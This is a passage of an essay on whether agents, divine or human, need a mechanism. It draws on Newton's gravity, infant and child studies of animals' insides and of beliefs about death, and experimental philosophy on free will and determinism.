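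A God of limited power may be more probable than an all-powerful one, even if infinite power is simpler. In *A God of Limited Power*, published in Philosophy Now, Philip Goff proposes a good God who may have been unable to create complex life except through natural selection. The horrors of evolution are harder to explain if God is all-powerful, because such a God could have created people fully formed. If describing the limit took 10 bits, Goff's hypothesis would start out 1,024 times less probable than Swinburne's. It would still end up more probable if it made the history of life more than 1,024 times as likely as Swinburne's does.

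### Newton and the missing mechanism

The best defense of mechanism-free agents is that every explanation stops somewhere. In David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), Philo says that if the order of the material world needs a cause, so does the order in the mind that designed it. Cleanthes answers that in ordinary life we accept a cause without knowing what caused it. Adelstein's essay similarly argues that if neither side can explain why anything exists, theism leaves God unexplained and naturalism leaves the physical world unexplained.

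Physics has a famous precedent in Isaac Newton's *Principia* (1687), which stated that any two bodies attract each other with a force proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. It didn't explain how the Sun could pull on the Earth across empty space. Leibniz complained that this made gravity a perpetual miracle. In the second edition (1713), Newton replied that he had not been able to discover the cause of gravity from the phenomena and would not invent one.

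Newton could refuse to propose a mechanism for gravity because his inverse-square law worked without one. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple on a tree, so gravity there should be 3,600 times weaker. An apple accelerates at 9.8 metres per second every second, so the Moon should accelerate at 9.8/3,600, or about 0.0027. Its actual acceleration, calculated from its distance and the length of the month, is also about 0.0027.

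A mechanism would not necessarily have improved Newton's theory of gravity. His friend Nicolas Fatio de Duillier suggested that tiny particles fly in all directions and push bodies together, because each body shields the other from some of them. Henri Poincaré later calculated that such particles would heat the Earth catastrophically.

Newton's refusal to propose a mechanism for gravity does not show that gravity has none, and he didn't think it did. In a letter of 1693 he called it absurd that one body could act on another through a vacuum with nothing to convey the force. But Einstein's theory, which replaced his, explains gravity by the curvature of space and time and gives no mechanism for that curvature either. This raises the question of why a theist may not end an explanation with a mind if physicists may end one with an equation.

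One answer is that a basic law is short and exact, while an agent has many abilities that must work together, as the shopkeeper's knowledge and aims do. Newton's law of gravity, for example, takes one line and one measured constant. A theory that treats all of an agent's abilities as basic must either list them and say how they fit together or find a short rule from which they follow.

Physics is more complicated than this contrast suggests. The standard model of particle physics contains at least 19 numbers that physicists have to measure because no theory predicts them. At ten digits each, they would take about 630 bits, and a full description would also need the equations and the initial state of the universe. If a mind really were basic and simple to describe, its description could be shorter than that.

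But the bits physicists use to specify their theories make precise predictions possible. Specifying a digit takes about 3.3 bits, and correctly predicting one that a rival theory leaves open offsets the same number. The standard model predicts the electron's magnetism correctly to more than ten digits, and the same 19 numbers are used to predict many other measurements. Exact predictions also allow a small error to count against a law. By the 1880s astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was turning by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's law allowed, an angle that a coin would cover from about a hundred metres away. Nobody could adjust the law to fit this without spoiling its other predictions, and Einstein's theory eventually explained the discrepancy. It is hard to imagine one so small counting against a hypothesis about what God wants.

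A theist can also offer a short rule, that God knows everything and does what is best. Adelstein maintains that goodness is basic, unlike a refrigerator, which has a short name but many parts. If so, the phrase "unlimited goodness" hides no complexity. But then an even shorter hypothesis is available, which the philosopher John Leslie has defended, that the universe exists because it is good that it should. This doesn't require anyone to know what is good or to choose it. If the rule alone explains the universe, the agent is unnecessary. Otherwise, we need to know what the agent's knowing and choosing add to the explanation, and that brings back the abilities the rule was supposed to replace.

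Some theists think God is a better place to stop explaining than the laws of physics, because God exists necessarily, whereas the laws might have been different. Adelstein finds this promising, though he isn't sure the argument works. If it does, it explains why there is a God, but not how something without parts can distinguish the best world from the second best.

Gravity shows that an explanation isn't defective just because it lacks a mechanism. So to reject an agent that has no mechanism, a critic has to argue that the agent is too complicated to be basic or that its purposes are too vague to explain anything, not just ask how it works.

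### How the cost could fall

Independent evidence that agents without a mechanism exist would make it easier to accept another. Adelstein compares God to a burglar who took some of his valuables and left others. The burglar's choice is odd, but it is still reasonable to believe that a burglar did it. Alexander answers that we already know there are burglars, and that if we also knew there were gods who performed miracles, it would be much easier to believe that one of them was behind a particular event. Similarly, when physicists found a second type of neutrino in 1962, they had already detected the first.

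Firm predictions that come true could make even a very improbable agent credible. Suppose a ghost takes 20 bits to describe, so that its prior probability is about one in a million. If its believers correctly predict which of 1,000 tickets it will move tonight, the odds rise to about 1 in 1,000. A second success brings them close to even, and a third raises them to about 950 to 1 in favour. A conjuror could produce the same results and has a much higher prior than a ghost, so the experimenters would have to exclude trickery with great care. If the believers had said that the ghost never failed, one wrong prediction would refute their claim.

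Evidence that people can perceive or think without a working brain would help too, although it would leave open whether something immaterial with parts were responsible. Sam Parnia and colleagues looked for such evidence in a study of cardiac arrest published in 2014. They put up about 1,000 shelves in hospitals, with pictures that could be seen only from the ceiling. Of 140 survivors they interviewed, two remembered seeing or hearing what had happened during their resuscitation. Both had been in areas without shelves, so neither could have seen a picture.

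## What infants, children and adults across cultures assume lies inside an agent

People had ideas about what makes an agent act long before anyone knew what a brain does. Psychologists study these ideas in babies and children who have not yet learned how brains work, and in adults from societies with very different beliefs. They ask whether people expect an agent to have something inside it, and whether people think its mind could exist without its body. The same child might believe that a cat has organs inside it and that its mind still wants milk after its body dies.

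### Hollow animals

Babies tend to look longer at things that surprise them. *Young Infants Have Biological Expectations About Animals* (Setoh, Wu and colleagues, 2013) used this to test whether 8-month-olds expect animals to have insides. The infants watched unfamiliar objects, some of which moved by themselves, responded to a person, or did both. *On Learning Animal-ness* (Hughes, 2013) describes a can that quacked as if it were having a conversation with a researcher. An experimenter then turned the objects over to show that they were hollow. Infants looked longer if a hollow object had both moved by itself and responded, but not if it had done only one of these.

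Fur could replace responding as a cue. Infants also looked longer if a furry can that had moved by itself turned out to be hollow, or if it rattled when someone shook it. A can that rattles has something inside, so the infants seem to have expected an animal to be full, not just to contain something.

Rochel Gelman, a member of the team, had proposed in 1990 that people are born with an "innards principle", the belief that things that move by themselves have something inside that lets them do so. This comes close to expecting a mechanism, but it also suggests that any hollow object that moves by itself should surprise infants, and plain hollow objects did not. Renée Baillargeon, who led the research, says in the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Who’s got guts?* that babies credit every self-propelled object with internal energy. If so, they may think that a plain box has energy and still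 accept that it is empty, in which case they would be assuming an inner cause without inner parts. This is only a possibility, since infants may fail to look longer for many reasons.

Baillargeon suggests that infants' expectation about insides may come from an inborn understanding of biology or from our ancestors' dealings with predators and prey. A predator can't attack without its insides, and people can eat the insides of prey. Only the first of these facts concerns how an animal acts.

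In *Infants’ Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions*, Kominsky, Li and Carey (2022) ran a different version of the experiment with 16 ten-month-olds from the Boston area. Each infant saw films of two puppets, one with fur and one with feathers. One puppet moved back and forth by itself, and an actor pushed and pulled the other along the same path at the same speed. When the actor showed that both were hollow, infants looked at the self-moving puppet for an average of 33.8 seconds and at the other for 23.3.

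This supports the original finding, but less strongly than it first seems. Infants already looked longer at the self-moving puppet (34.3 seconds against 27.6) when the actor picked up and tilted each puppet, before revealing that it was hollow. The difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053), but it was almost two-thirds as large as the difference after the reveal. The infants may simply have found the self-moving puppet more interesting, though the researchers tried to prevent this by continuing each film until the infant lost interest.

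Their other experiments suggest that infants don't always work out where a movement came from. In one, 16 more infants watched one puppet run into the other and stop, and the other then moved off. To adults, the first puppet seems to have knocked the second one along. The infants looked for about the same time at each puppet when it turned out to be hollow (30.7 and 28.6 seconds). In another experiment, a plain box ran into a furry puppet, and infants looked longer if the puppet was hollow than if the box was, even though only the box had started moving by itself.

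An object's appearance also affects whether infants pay attention to its insides. In *Animacy cues facilitate 10-month-olds' categorization of novel objects with similar insides*, infants grouped new objects by what was inside them when the objects had eyes on top, but not when the objects had spoons there instead.

### What four-year-olds put inside a puppet

Children who can talk give more direct evidence. *What Preschoolers Know About Animate and Inanimate Objects* cites Susan Carey's finding that four-year-olds tended to say worms have hearts but twigs don't, although they knew little about hearts. Henry Wellman found that children of this age think only animate things have brains.

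Simons and Keil (1995), in *An Abstract to Concrete Shift in the Development of Biological Thought*, asked children in five studies what could be inside animals and machines. Children of all ages expected animals and machines to have different insides, but they didn't seem to have concrete ideas of what those insides were like until about age 8. Preschoolers made many more mistakes than older children.

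Kominsky, Shafto and Bonawitz (2021), in *There's something inside*, combined this method with the puppets. They told 92 American four-year-olds that the puppets came from alien planets and that somebody had mixed up their X-rays. The children saw one puppet move by itself and a person move the other, then chose an X-ray for each. One X-ray showed clockwork, one showed organs, and one was empty.

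Of 92 children, 20 chose the empty X-ray for the self-moving puppet and 31 chose it for the puppet a person had moved. About 31 would have chosen it if they had all guessed, so the second result is not evidence of what they expected. The difference between the puppets was only just significant (p = 0.046). Across both puppets, children picked clockwork 74 times and organs 59 times, which is not a reliable preference. They did better than chance at matching organs to a sheep and clockwork to a motorcycle, although 24 thought the sheep was empty.

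The children may have had ideas that the choices didn't allow them to express. Some may have thought the puppets were toys, or realised there was a hand inside. They may also have matched the more complicated behaviour with a more complicated picture, without thinking about agents. But judging complexity is hard at this age. When Ahl, Amir and Keil asked children how complex real objects were inside (*The world within*, 2020), five- and six-year-olds succeeded but four-year-olds did not.

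Four-year-olds understand that a part inside an object can have an effect. In *The Blicket Within*, they recognised that objects with different internal parts did different things, and that moving a part to another object moved its effect too. It is less clear that they think of animals this way. In 1996 Susan Gelman and Gail Gottfried showed preschoolers films of unfamiliar animals and toys. The children tended to say that an animal moved by itself, even when a hand was visibly carrying it.

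In 2005 Gottfried and Gelman distinguished two beliefs a child might have about why an animal moves. She might think that something inside the animal makes it move, or that the animal moves by a power of its own, which they called *immanence*. Kominsky and colleagues cite that study when suggesting that children's ideas about how insides cause behaviour may be very abstract. If nothing outside an object explains its movement, a child may infer a cause inside it without expecting any particular parts.

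Nobody has shown that infants or preschoolers expect an agent to have a mechanism, with parts that work together. They seem to expect an inner cause, and they expect animals to be filled. Neither expectation requires a mechanism, since a soul without parts could be an inner cause and a bag of sand is filled.

### Whether babies see people as objects

In *Descartes' Baby* (2004), Paul Bloom argued that people are natural dualists, who from infancy think about minds and bodies in separate ways. He drew on an experiment he had run with Valerie Kuhlmeier and Karen Wynn, published the same year. It relied on the fact that an object can't get from one place to another without passing through the space between.

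If a block goes behind one screen and a block comes out from behind another, but nothing crosses the gap between the screens, there must be two blocks. Five-month-olds seem to understand this, because they look longer if they are then shown only one. Kuhlmeier and colleagues found that infants did not respond this way when people went behind the screens. The researchers concluded that infants don't apply the rule of continuous motion to human beings and may not see people as material objects.

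David Rakison and Jessica Cicchino questioned this interpretation in a published comment. The conclusion depends on infants not looking longer, which could have other causes. For example, a baby often sees her father leave by one door and come back by another, so people may surprise her less than blocks do.

The experiment also tested continuous motion, not solidity. Rebecca Saxe, Tania Tzelnic and Susan Carey tested solidity in 2006 and concluded that five-month-olds know people are solid, like objects. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* treats this as an expectation infants have about both agents and objects. If infants think people can't pass through walls, they don't think of people as ghosts. Even if infants did make an exception for how people move, this wouldn't show what they think is inside people.

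### What a dead mouse still wants

Researchers can also test whether people think a mind depends on a body by asking them about death. A child who believes that wanting and knowing need a working body should say that they stop at death.

In 2004 Jesse Bering and David Bjorklund put on a puppet show in which an alligator eats a mouse. They then asked children whether the dead mouse still had various needs, feelings and thoughts. Even 4- to 6-year-olds said that biological processes had stopped, though 6- to 8-year-olds said so more consistently. Asked about psychological states, the youngest children were as likely to say that the mouse could still be hungry as that it could still think. Older children, up to age 12, were more likely to say that it could still think than that it could still be hungry. In a final experiment, older children and adults tended to say that the mouse still had knowledge,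 emotions and desires.

Bering explained this by the limits of imagination. People can easily imagine that a dead mouse isn't hungry, because they have been without hunger themselves. But nobody remembers having no thoughts at all, so it is harder to imagine that the mouse has none.

The youngest children's answers don't fit intuitive dualism very well, because a child who thinks a dead mouse is still hungry isn't separating its mind from its body. The questions may also have affected the answers, since asking whether a dead mouse still wants to go home suggests that it can still want things. Children may also have treated the show as a game.

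In 2005 Bering, Bjorklund and Carlos Hernández Blasi asked 168 children in Spain similar questions. Children at both Catholic and secular schools were more likely to say that mental states continue after death than that biological processes do. Children at Catholic schools were more likely than those at secular schools to say that either continues. Religious teaching therefore affects the answers, but it doesn't explain why the children at secular schools made the same distinction. Those children may still have picked up religious ideas outside school, since they live in a country with churches and cemeteries.

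Natalie Emmons and Deborah Kelemen (2014) avoided this difficulty by asking 283 children in Ecuador, aged 5 to 12, what they had been able to do before they were conceived. Some lived in a city and others in rural communities of the Shuar, an indigenous people. Older children said they had had fewer abilities. But both the city and the Shuar children were more likely to say that they had had emotions and desires than that they had been able to see or get hungry. Probably nobody had taught them this. However, the wording of the questions may have led them to imagine themselves as already existing, since "you" has to refer to somebody.

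### A priest's story and a doctor's

Paul Harris and Marta Giménez (2005) told Spanish children two stories about the death of a grandparent, one religious and one medical. After each story, the children said whether various parts of the grandparent's body and mind still worked. After the religious story, they were more likely to say that these parts still worked. They were also more likely to say this about the mind than about the body, and eleven-year-olds said it more often than seven-year-olds.

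Many of the children gave both kinds of answer, depending on the story. They cited what happens to a body to explain why functions had stopped, and what God does to explain why functions continued. So a child's answers in a single interview may reflect the way of thinking that the story prompted rather than what the child assumes by default.

Astuti and Harris (2008) studied people aged 8 to 71 in a village in Madagascar where people honour their ancestors. Participants heard a story about either a corpse or the rituals that people perform for the dead. Most said that most functions end at death, but those who heard the story about rituals were more likely to say that some mental functions continue. Adults said this more often than children, especially about knowing and remembering.

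Astuti and Harris also asked younger children about the death of a bird and of a person. Five-year-olds gave no consistent answers, while seven-year-olds consistently said that everything stops, including the mind. The seven-year-olds were less inclined than adults to say that the dead can think, the opposite of what we would expect if people started out believing that minds survive and had to learn otherwise. Children in this village apparently learned that death ends everything before they learned that ancestors remember.

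Culture can reverse the usual belief that more mental than biological functions continue after death. In 2017 Rachel Watson-Jones and colleagues compared people in Austin, Texas, with people on Tanna, an island in Vanuatu. The Americans expressed the usual belief whether or not the story they heard had religious elements. On Tanna, people who heard a story with religious elements said that more biological than mental functions continue.

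### Dualism in six populations

H. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2021) ran the broadest test so far of what such answers imply about intuitive dualism. They asked people in six populations, including several outside the West, which of a person's traits continue after death. As in earlier studies, people were more likely to say that knowledge and desires continue than that bodily functions do. But in all six populations, most people usually answered that the trait stops.

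Both results can be true because one is a difference and the other is a total. Suppose 30 people out of 100 say a dead man still knows things, and 10 say he still gets hungry. Three times as many people think his knowledge survives as think his hunger does, but 70 think his knowledge does not survive. Reporting only the difference can make a minority view look like human nature. Barrett and colleagues conclude that people can easily think in dualist terms but don't by default. They propose that people are "intuitive materialists", who assume that mental states end when the body dies unless something leads them to think otherwise.

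A defender of intuitive dualism can say that the difference still needs explaining. The explanation may be ordinary, since anyone can see that a corpse doesn't eat, but nobody can see that it no longer knows its children's names. The defender can also object that intuitive dualism is supposed to be unreflective, whereas questions about death invite considered answers, and adults may have learned to say that death is the end. That is less plausible for villagers in Madagascar who honour their ancestors, and whose children say that everything stops.

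In an experiment that didn't involve death, Bruce Hood, Nathalia Gjersoe and Bloom (2012) showed 5- and 6-year-olds a machine that seemed to make an exact copy of a live hamster. The children were more likely to say that the copy had the original's physical features, including hidden ones such as a marble it had swallowed, than that it had its memories. If they had thought that memories were in the hamster's body, like the marble, they should have expected the machine to copy them too. This is some of the best evidence that children don't think of remembering as something a mechanism does. It doesn't show that they think a hamster could remember without a body, because they may have had no idea where memories are.

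People can distinguish minds from bodies without thinking that either can exist alone. Kara Weisman and colleagues (2021) asked 711 adults and 693 children in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu what various beings can do, such as whether beetles get hungry or remember things, and looked at which answers went together. In all five countries, abilities such as remembering formed a different group from sensations such as hunger. Emotions went with the body in some places and with the mind in others, or formed their own group. Someone who distinguishes remembering from hunger could still think that both need a body.

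### Agents that have no body

Many people believe in agents without bodies. Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025), in *Belief as explanation*, point out that many supernatural agents have no physical presence, and that what matters to believers is that these agents have thoughts and desires. This shows that people can readily think about such agents, but it doesn't show what they assume makes those thoughts and desires possible.

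People who believe in a soul don't necessarily believe in an agent that thinks without a mechanism. Richert and Harris (2008) interviewed adults about the mind and the soul, and found that they generally thought the mind does the thinking and begins and ends with a person's life. They connected the soul less closely with birth and death, and gave it spiritual functions more often than cognitive ones. Someone with these views may believe that her soul will survive her without believing that it will be able to plan or calculate. The ancestors in Madagascar are a better example of agents without a living body, because adults there often say that the dead know and remember things.

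People may also imagine that a bodiless agent has limits that only a mechanism could give it. Justin Barrett and Frank Keil (1996) questioned American students, most of whom said that God can be everywhere and attend to everything at once. The students heard a story in which a boy catches his leg between rocks in a river and prays for help. God is answering a prayer somewhere else, and soon afterwards pushes a rock aside. Many students later remembered, wrongly, that God had finished answering the other prayer before helping the boy.

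The story may have encouraged this mistake, because it mentions one prayer before the other and says that some time passed. Still, people do have to finish one task before giving full attention to another, because a brain can do only so much at once. The students apparently understood God by thinking of a person like themselves, and so gave God a limit they had just said God doesn't have. They could have done this without picturing any working parts, just as a child can be sure that a puppet has something inside it without knowing whether it is clockwork or organs.

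## How people's judgements shift when a mechanism is described

Experimenters can tell adults how an agent works and then ask whether it still acts, chooses or deserves blame. Most such experiments are about human beings, and most of the stories they use describe *determinism*, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Determinism is different from mechanism, because a mechanism can work partly by chance, and the choices of a soul without parts could follow inevitably from its past. Many of the stories include both, so it is often hard to tell which one people are reacting to.

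### Whether people believe in agent causation

Shaun Nichols argued in *The folk psychology of free will* (2004) that even young children think of people as agent causes. In one experiment, children saw a person reach into a box and touch the bottom, and a ball drop to the bottom. They tended to say that the person could have done something else but the ball could not. Nichols also asked people to suppose that everything before an event had been the same. Most said that a pot of water would still have had to boil, but that someone who stole a candy bar would not have had to steal it, even with the same desires.

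Jason Turner and Eddy Nahmias replied in *Are the folk agent-causationists?* (2006) that these data don't support agent causation. People can say that a choice could have gone differently without saying what caused it. An event-causal libertarian would say the same, and so would someone who thinks that nature is a little random. People may also judge the two cases differently because they see boiling water as simple and a theft as complicated, like the weather.

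Nahmias (2006), in *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility*, reports a test of this last suggestion. Ninety-nine college students imagined that the universe was re-created over and over with the same starting conditions and laws. They said whether everything would happen the same way each time, including a lightning bolt hitting a particular tree, a woman choosing vanilla ice cream, and a woman deciding to steal a necklace. For the lightning, 42 said yes and 49 said no. For the ice cream the figures were 36 and 52, and for the necklace 36 and 55. The rest didn't know.

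Only nine of the 99 students said that the lightning would strike again every time but that the women might choose differently. Many should have said this if people thought that human choices were uniquely undetermined. Thirty said yes to all three questions and 40 said no to all three. About half of those 40 explained their answers by citing randomness or chaos in the universe. Thirteen students wrote that humans have choice or free will and so can produce different outcomes.

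Nahmias admits that the test has a flaw. Students were asked whether *everything* would happen the same way, so a student who thought that only human choices would vary might have said no to the lightning question too. But Nichols needs evidence that people think of the agent as a basic cause of the choice, not just that they think choices are undetermined, and neither his questions nor these test for that.

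### One decision, two descriptions

Nahmias believes that people usually fear that their actions are produced without their conscious deliberation and plans, rather than fearing determinism itself, and that a description in terms of brain chemistry suggests this. He tested the idea with Justin Coates and Trevor Kvaran in *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Mechanism* (2007). Some participants read about the Ertans, humanlike inhabitants of another planet, whose scientists had discovered that chemical reactions and neural processes in an Ertan's brain completely cause every decision. Other participants read that an Ertan's thoughts, desires and plans completely cause every decision. In both versions, earlier events completely caused whatever caused the decision.

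Participants who read the neural version were considerably less likely to say that Ertans have free will and are responsible for what they do. Determinism can't explain this, because both versions are equally deterministic. Unlike the psychological version, though, the neural version doesn't mention the thoughts and plans for which we normally hold people responsible, so some participants may have had less reason to think of Ertans as planning anything. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people think an action caused by neurons can't also be caused by desires.

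Changing the question can have as large an effect as changing the description. Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, described Universe A, where earlier events completely cause everything, including human decisions, and Universe B, where they completely cause everything except human decisions. When asked whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible, 86% of participants said no. Other participants read that Bill, who lives in Universe A, burned down his house to kill his wife and children so that he could be with his secretary, and 72% of them said he was fully morally responsible.

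The kind of crime also mattered. When a man in the determined universe cheated on his taxes, 23% said he could be fully responsible, compared with 64% when he raped a stranger. Nichols and Knobe suggested that strong feelings about a crime might distort people's judgement. Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues (2010) got similar answers to the general question from students in the United States, India, Hong Kong and Colombia.

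Nahmias objects to how the two universes are described. Participants read that Mary, in Universe B, "could have decided to have something different", and that decisions there don't have to happen as they do. They may infer that nobody in Universe A could ever have done anything else, which determinism doesn't imply. If someone closes a switch in a working circuit, the bulb must light, but it doesn't follow that the bulb had to light, because the switch could have stayed open. Similarly, determinism implies that John had to choose French fries given that exact past, but the past might have been different. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough for free will, and if the description seems to settle the question, participants' answers can't show what they would otherwise have thought.

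### Whether wants seem to do nothing

Nahmias and Dylan Murray made this worry precise in *Experimental Philosophy on Free Will* (2010). They suggested that many people who deny free will in a determined universe do so because they think determinism involves *bypassing*, meaning that people would do what they do whatever they thought, wanted or decided. A knee-jerk reflex is like this, because the leg kicks whether or not the person wants it to. But in a determined universe a woman can still press a switch because she wants light, and if she had not wanted light, she might have left the switch alone. It is therefore a mistake to infer bypassing from determinism.

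In *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*, Murray and Nahmias (2012) gave some participants Nichols and Knobe's description and others a description of a universe that is re-created again and again. Participants rated statements about free will, responsibility and blame, along with four statements about bypassing, such as "what a person wants has no effect on what they end up doing". The more strongly people agreed with the bypassing statements, the less willing they were to attribute free will and responsibility. The correlation was −0.734, so differences on one scale accounted for about 54% of the differences on the other.

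Part of this correlation may come from the choice of statements. One of the four was that a person "has no control over what they do". Someone who thinks free will requires an undetermined choice might well agree with that without being confused. Agreeing with the other three statements, about decisions, wants and beliefs, is better evidence of a mistake.

People can understand that a process is determined and that its intermediate steps still matter, but they have trouble doing so for human action in particular. When Joshua Knobe asked about a determined universe, participants tended to deny that computers' programs and data have no effect on what the computers do, and that people's emotions have no effect on their facial expressions. Oisín Deery and colleagues found that people think a volcanic eruption in such a universe still depends on the physical processes that lead up to it.

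### Which judgement comes first

In *The Lesson of Bypassing* (2013), Rose and Nichols think that Murray and Nahmias have the order of events backwards. According to Murray and Nahmias, people who read about determinism infer that wants and decisions have no effect (bypassing), and therefore deny free will. Rose and Nichols suggest that people deny free will first, and therefore agree that wants and decisions have no effect. A correlation between the two judgements fits either order. Murray and Nahmias tested the reverse order on their own data and found that it fitted too.

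The two orders predict different results. If people deny free will only because they infer bypassing, then among people who agree equally with the bypassing statements, answers about free will should not depend on which universe they were asked about. If Rose and Nichols are right, then among people who give the same answers about free will and responsibility, answers about bypassing should not depend on the universe.

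Rose and Nichols recruited 66 people online and kept the answers of 60. Everyone read about both of Nichols and Knobe's universes, then answered questions about either the determined or the undetermined one. The data didn't differ significantly from Rose and Nichols's predictions (p = 0.34) but differed clearly from those of the bypassing hypothesis (p = 0.001).

This method is ingenious but not decisive. Sixty people are few for comparing causal models, and it covers only the judgements that the experimenters measured. Rose and Nichols accept that they can't exclude models with some further cause, and their next experiment suggests one. They asked separate groups about a decision to eat French fries, a sum done in the head, or a tree falling in an earthquake, all in a determined universe. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether people's thoughts and wants, the numbers, or the shaking of the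 earth had no effect on the result. They also said whether the event happened at all in that universe.

| Story | Average agreement that there was "no effect" | Said that it doesn't happen there |
|---|---|---|
| People make decisions | 4.75 | 47% |
| People add numbers | 3.50 | 12% |
| Trees fall over | 2.00 | 0% |

Nearly half of the participants said that nobody in a determined universe makes decisions, and they agreed more strongly than the others that thoughts and wants have no effect. Rose and Nichols conclude that many people think decisions are by nature undetermined. If so, people who agree that wants have no effect on actions might mean that there are no decisions for wants to affect. Rose and Nichols compare this to saying that random processes have no effect on behaviour in a determined universe, which is true because such a universe has none.

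The comparison between deciding and adding is inexact, because the question about decisions concerned what people "think and want", while the question about sums concerned "the numbers they add". It is easier to see that 39 + 6 gives a different answer from 39 + 7 than to see that somebody's thinking affects the answer. Rose and Nichols also excluded 63 of their 158 participants, or 40%, for failing simple questions about the story.

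A third experiment, with 103 participants, used stories that were more alike. In one, John looks at a menu and says "French fries". In the other, Mark looks at the prices and says "$6" when a friend asks what fries and a soda cost. On a scale from 1 to 6, people who read John's story first gave an average of 3.94 to the statement that he made a decision, while people who read Mark's story first gave an average of 4.77 to the statement that he added the prices. The difference was significant, but both averages were above the midpoint of 3.5, so on average people leaned towards saying that John made a decision, even though the past completely caused what he said. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people are reluctant to attribute decisions in a determined universe, but not that they generally believe there are none.

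Murray and Nahmias had also tried to correct the mistake directly, by telling some participants that the determined universe did not involve bypassing. These participants attributed more free will and responsibility, as one would expect if inferring bypassing had led people to deny them. But with Nichols and Knobe's description, the correction reduced the proportion who gave bypassing answers only from 66% to 49%. Murray and Nahmias think the description suggests bypassing so strongly that the correction seemed to contradict it. Rose and Nichols think participants couldn't combine a determined universe with real decisions. Both explanations fit these figures, but a better description could remove most of the effect only if Murray and Nahmias are right.

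### Reading chance into a determined world

Misunderstanding determinism can also make people more willing to attribute free will and responsibility. In *Surveying Freedom* (Nahmias, Morris and colleagues, 2005), participants imagined a supercomputer that uses the laws of nature and the state of the whole world to predict correctly, before Jeremy is born, that he will rob a bank. About three-quarters said that Jeremy robbed it of his own free will. Across three such stories, between two-thirds and four-fifths of participants said that agents in determined universes act freely and are responsible.

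In *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics* (2020), Thomas Nadelhoffer, David Rose, Wesley Buckwalter and Shaun Nichols re-examined two of the best-known studies of this kind. They checked whether participants who attributed free will had accepted that the agent's choice was inevitable given the past. These participants largely had not, because they had imported their ordinary belief that people could choose otherwise into a story that excluded it. Since they hadn't imagined a determined choice, their answers were not judgements that such a choice can be free.

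The two mistakes push the results in opposite directions, because inferring bypassing makes people deny free will and imagining undetermined choices makes them attribute it. *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism* tested for both mistakes, and for fatalism (the belief that an outcome will happen whatever anyone does), in two preregistered studies, whose methods the researchers had fixed in advance. Misunderstanding was so common that the paper calls the results alarming. Excluding the people who misunderstand is an imperfect solution, because those who remain may not be typical. Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues (2019) surveyed 5,268 people in 20 countries and found that those who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to see free will as incompatible with determinism.

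A more careful explanation may help participants without excluding them. *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise* describes experiments that drew people's attention to two abilities. The first is to choose differently with exactly the same past. The second, which G. E. Moore had in mind, is to choose differently if one's past or wishes had been different. An agent in a determined universe can have only the second. After considering the difference, participants tended to judge that determinism rules out free will and responsibility. Some of the stories described the determinism in terms of the brain.

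So misunderstanding isn't the only reason people are reluctant to call determined agents free. But the explanation meant to correct it may also influence their answers. Someone who has just read that a determined agent lacks one of two abilities may assume that the missing ability is the important one. Nahmias had a similar worry about the contrast Nichols and Knobe drew between their universes.

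Knobe argues in The Experimental Philosophy Blog's *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (2025) that researchers should stop treating the odder answers as errors. He says that others have often replicated the bypassing result, and that it holds for people but not for computers. Participants even tend to deny that someone in a determined universe could crave ice cream, resist the craving and not buy any. Because resisting ice cream is so ordinary, he thinks people must see determinism as a threat to human agency in general, not just to moral responsibility.

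If Knobe is right, many people are less willing to treat a person as acting when they learn that earlier causes settle everything the person does. They may still believe that acting requires a brain. Someone can think, roughly as O'Connor does, that a choice depends on a great deal of machinery and that the machinery must leave more than one choice open.

### A scanner that is never wrong

Nahmias points out in *Is Free Will an Illusion?* that philosophers who worried about free will used to look mainly to physics, but neuroscience and psychology now raise similar worries. *It's OK if 'My Brain Made Me Do It'* (2014), which he wrote with Jason Shepard and Shane Reuter, describes a future brain scanner that a woman named Jill wears as a cap for a month. From her brain activity, neuroscientists predict everything she will think and do with 100% accuracy, including how she will vote, before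 she is aware of having decided.

Most participants, who were students, said that Jill still voted of her own free will, but they answered differently when the neuroscientists could also change her brain activity to alter her decision. The answers followed the same pattern in a second experiment, which emphasised that her mental states just are brain states, and in a third, which replaced the neuroscientists with mind readers who needed no scanner. Participants seemed to care whether somebody else controlled Jill, not what her mind was made of, which fits the reaction many people have to the story of Norm and the Martians.

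Nahmias and Morgan Thompson use such results to argue against Knobe in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*. Knobe had proposed that people think of the self as something beyond all the mind's states and processes, which attends to them and then chooses freely. Nahmias and Thompson reply that people who believed in such a self should be puzzled that brain activity could reveal its decisions before it had made them. Such people should say that the scanner could never work or that Jill's self had no part in what she did, but most participants said neither.

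This is the most direct evidence against the idea that ordinary people imagine a chooser with no mechanism behind it, but it depends on participants having taken the story seriously. Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter acknowledged that some may not have absorbed that every decision was predictable with complete accuracy. That doubt has grown since 2020, because a participant who reads undetermined choices into a story about a supercomputer can do the same with a story about a scanner. She would then be crediting Jill with the freedom to act against the neuroscientists' predictions, which Jill doesn't have in the story.

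### Neuroscience and belief in souls

Questions about free will measure belief in an immaterial agent only indirectly. In *Neuroscience and the Soul* (2013), Jesse Preston, Ryan Ritter and Justin Hepler asked about the soul itself. In two experiments, participants learned about neuroscience that either explained the mind well through mechanisms or left important gaps. Participants expressed less belief in the soul after learning of strong explanations, and more after the gaps were emphasised.

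Preston and colleagues infer that people treat the brain and the soul as competing explanations, so that support for one weakens the other. That seems reasonable, but the experiments measured what people said soon after reading, not whether they changed their minds for good. People could also shift their answers slightly on a questionnaire while believing firmly in souls throughout. And many adults don't think the soul does the thinking, so a lower rating for the soul needn't mean they have changed their view of what thinks and decides.

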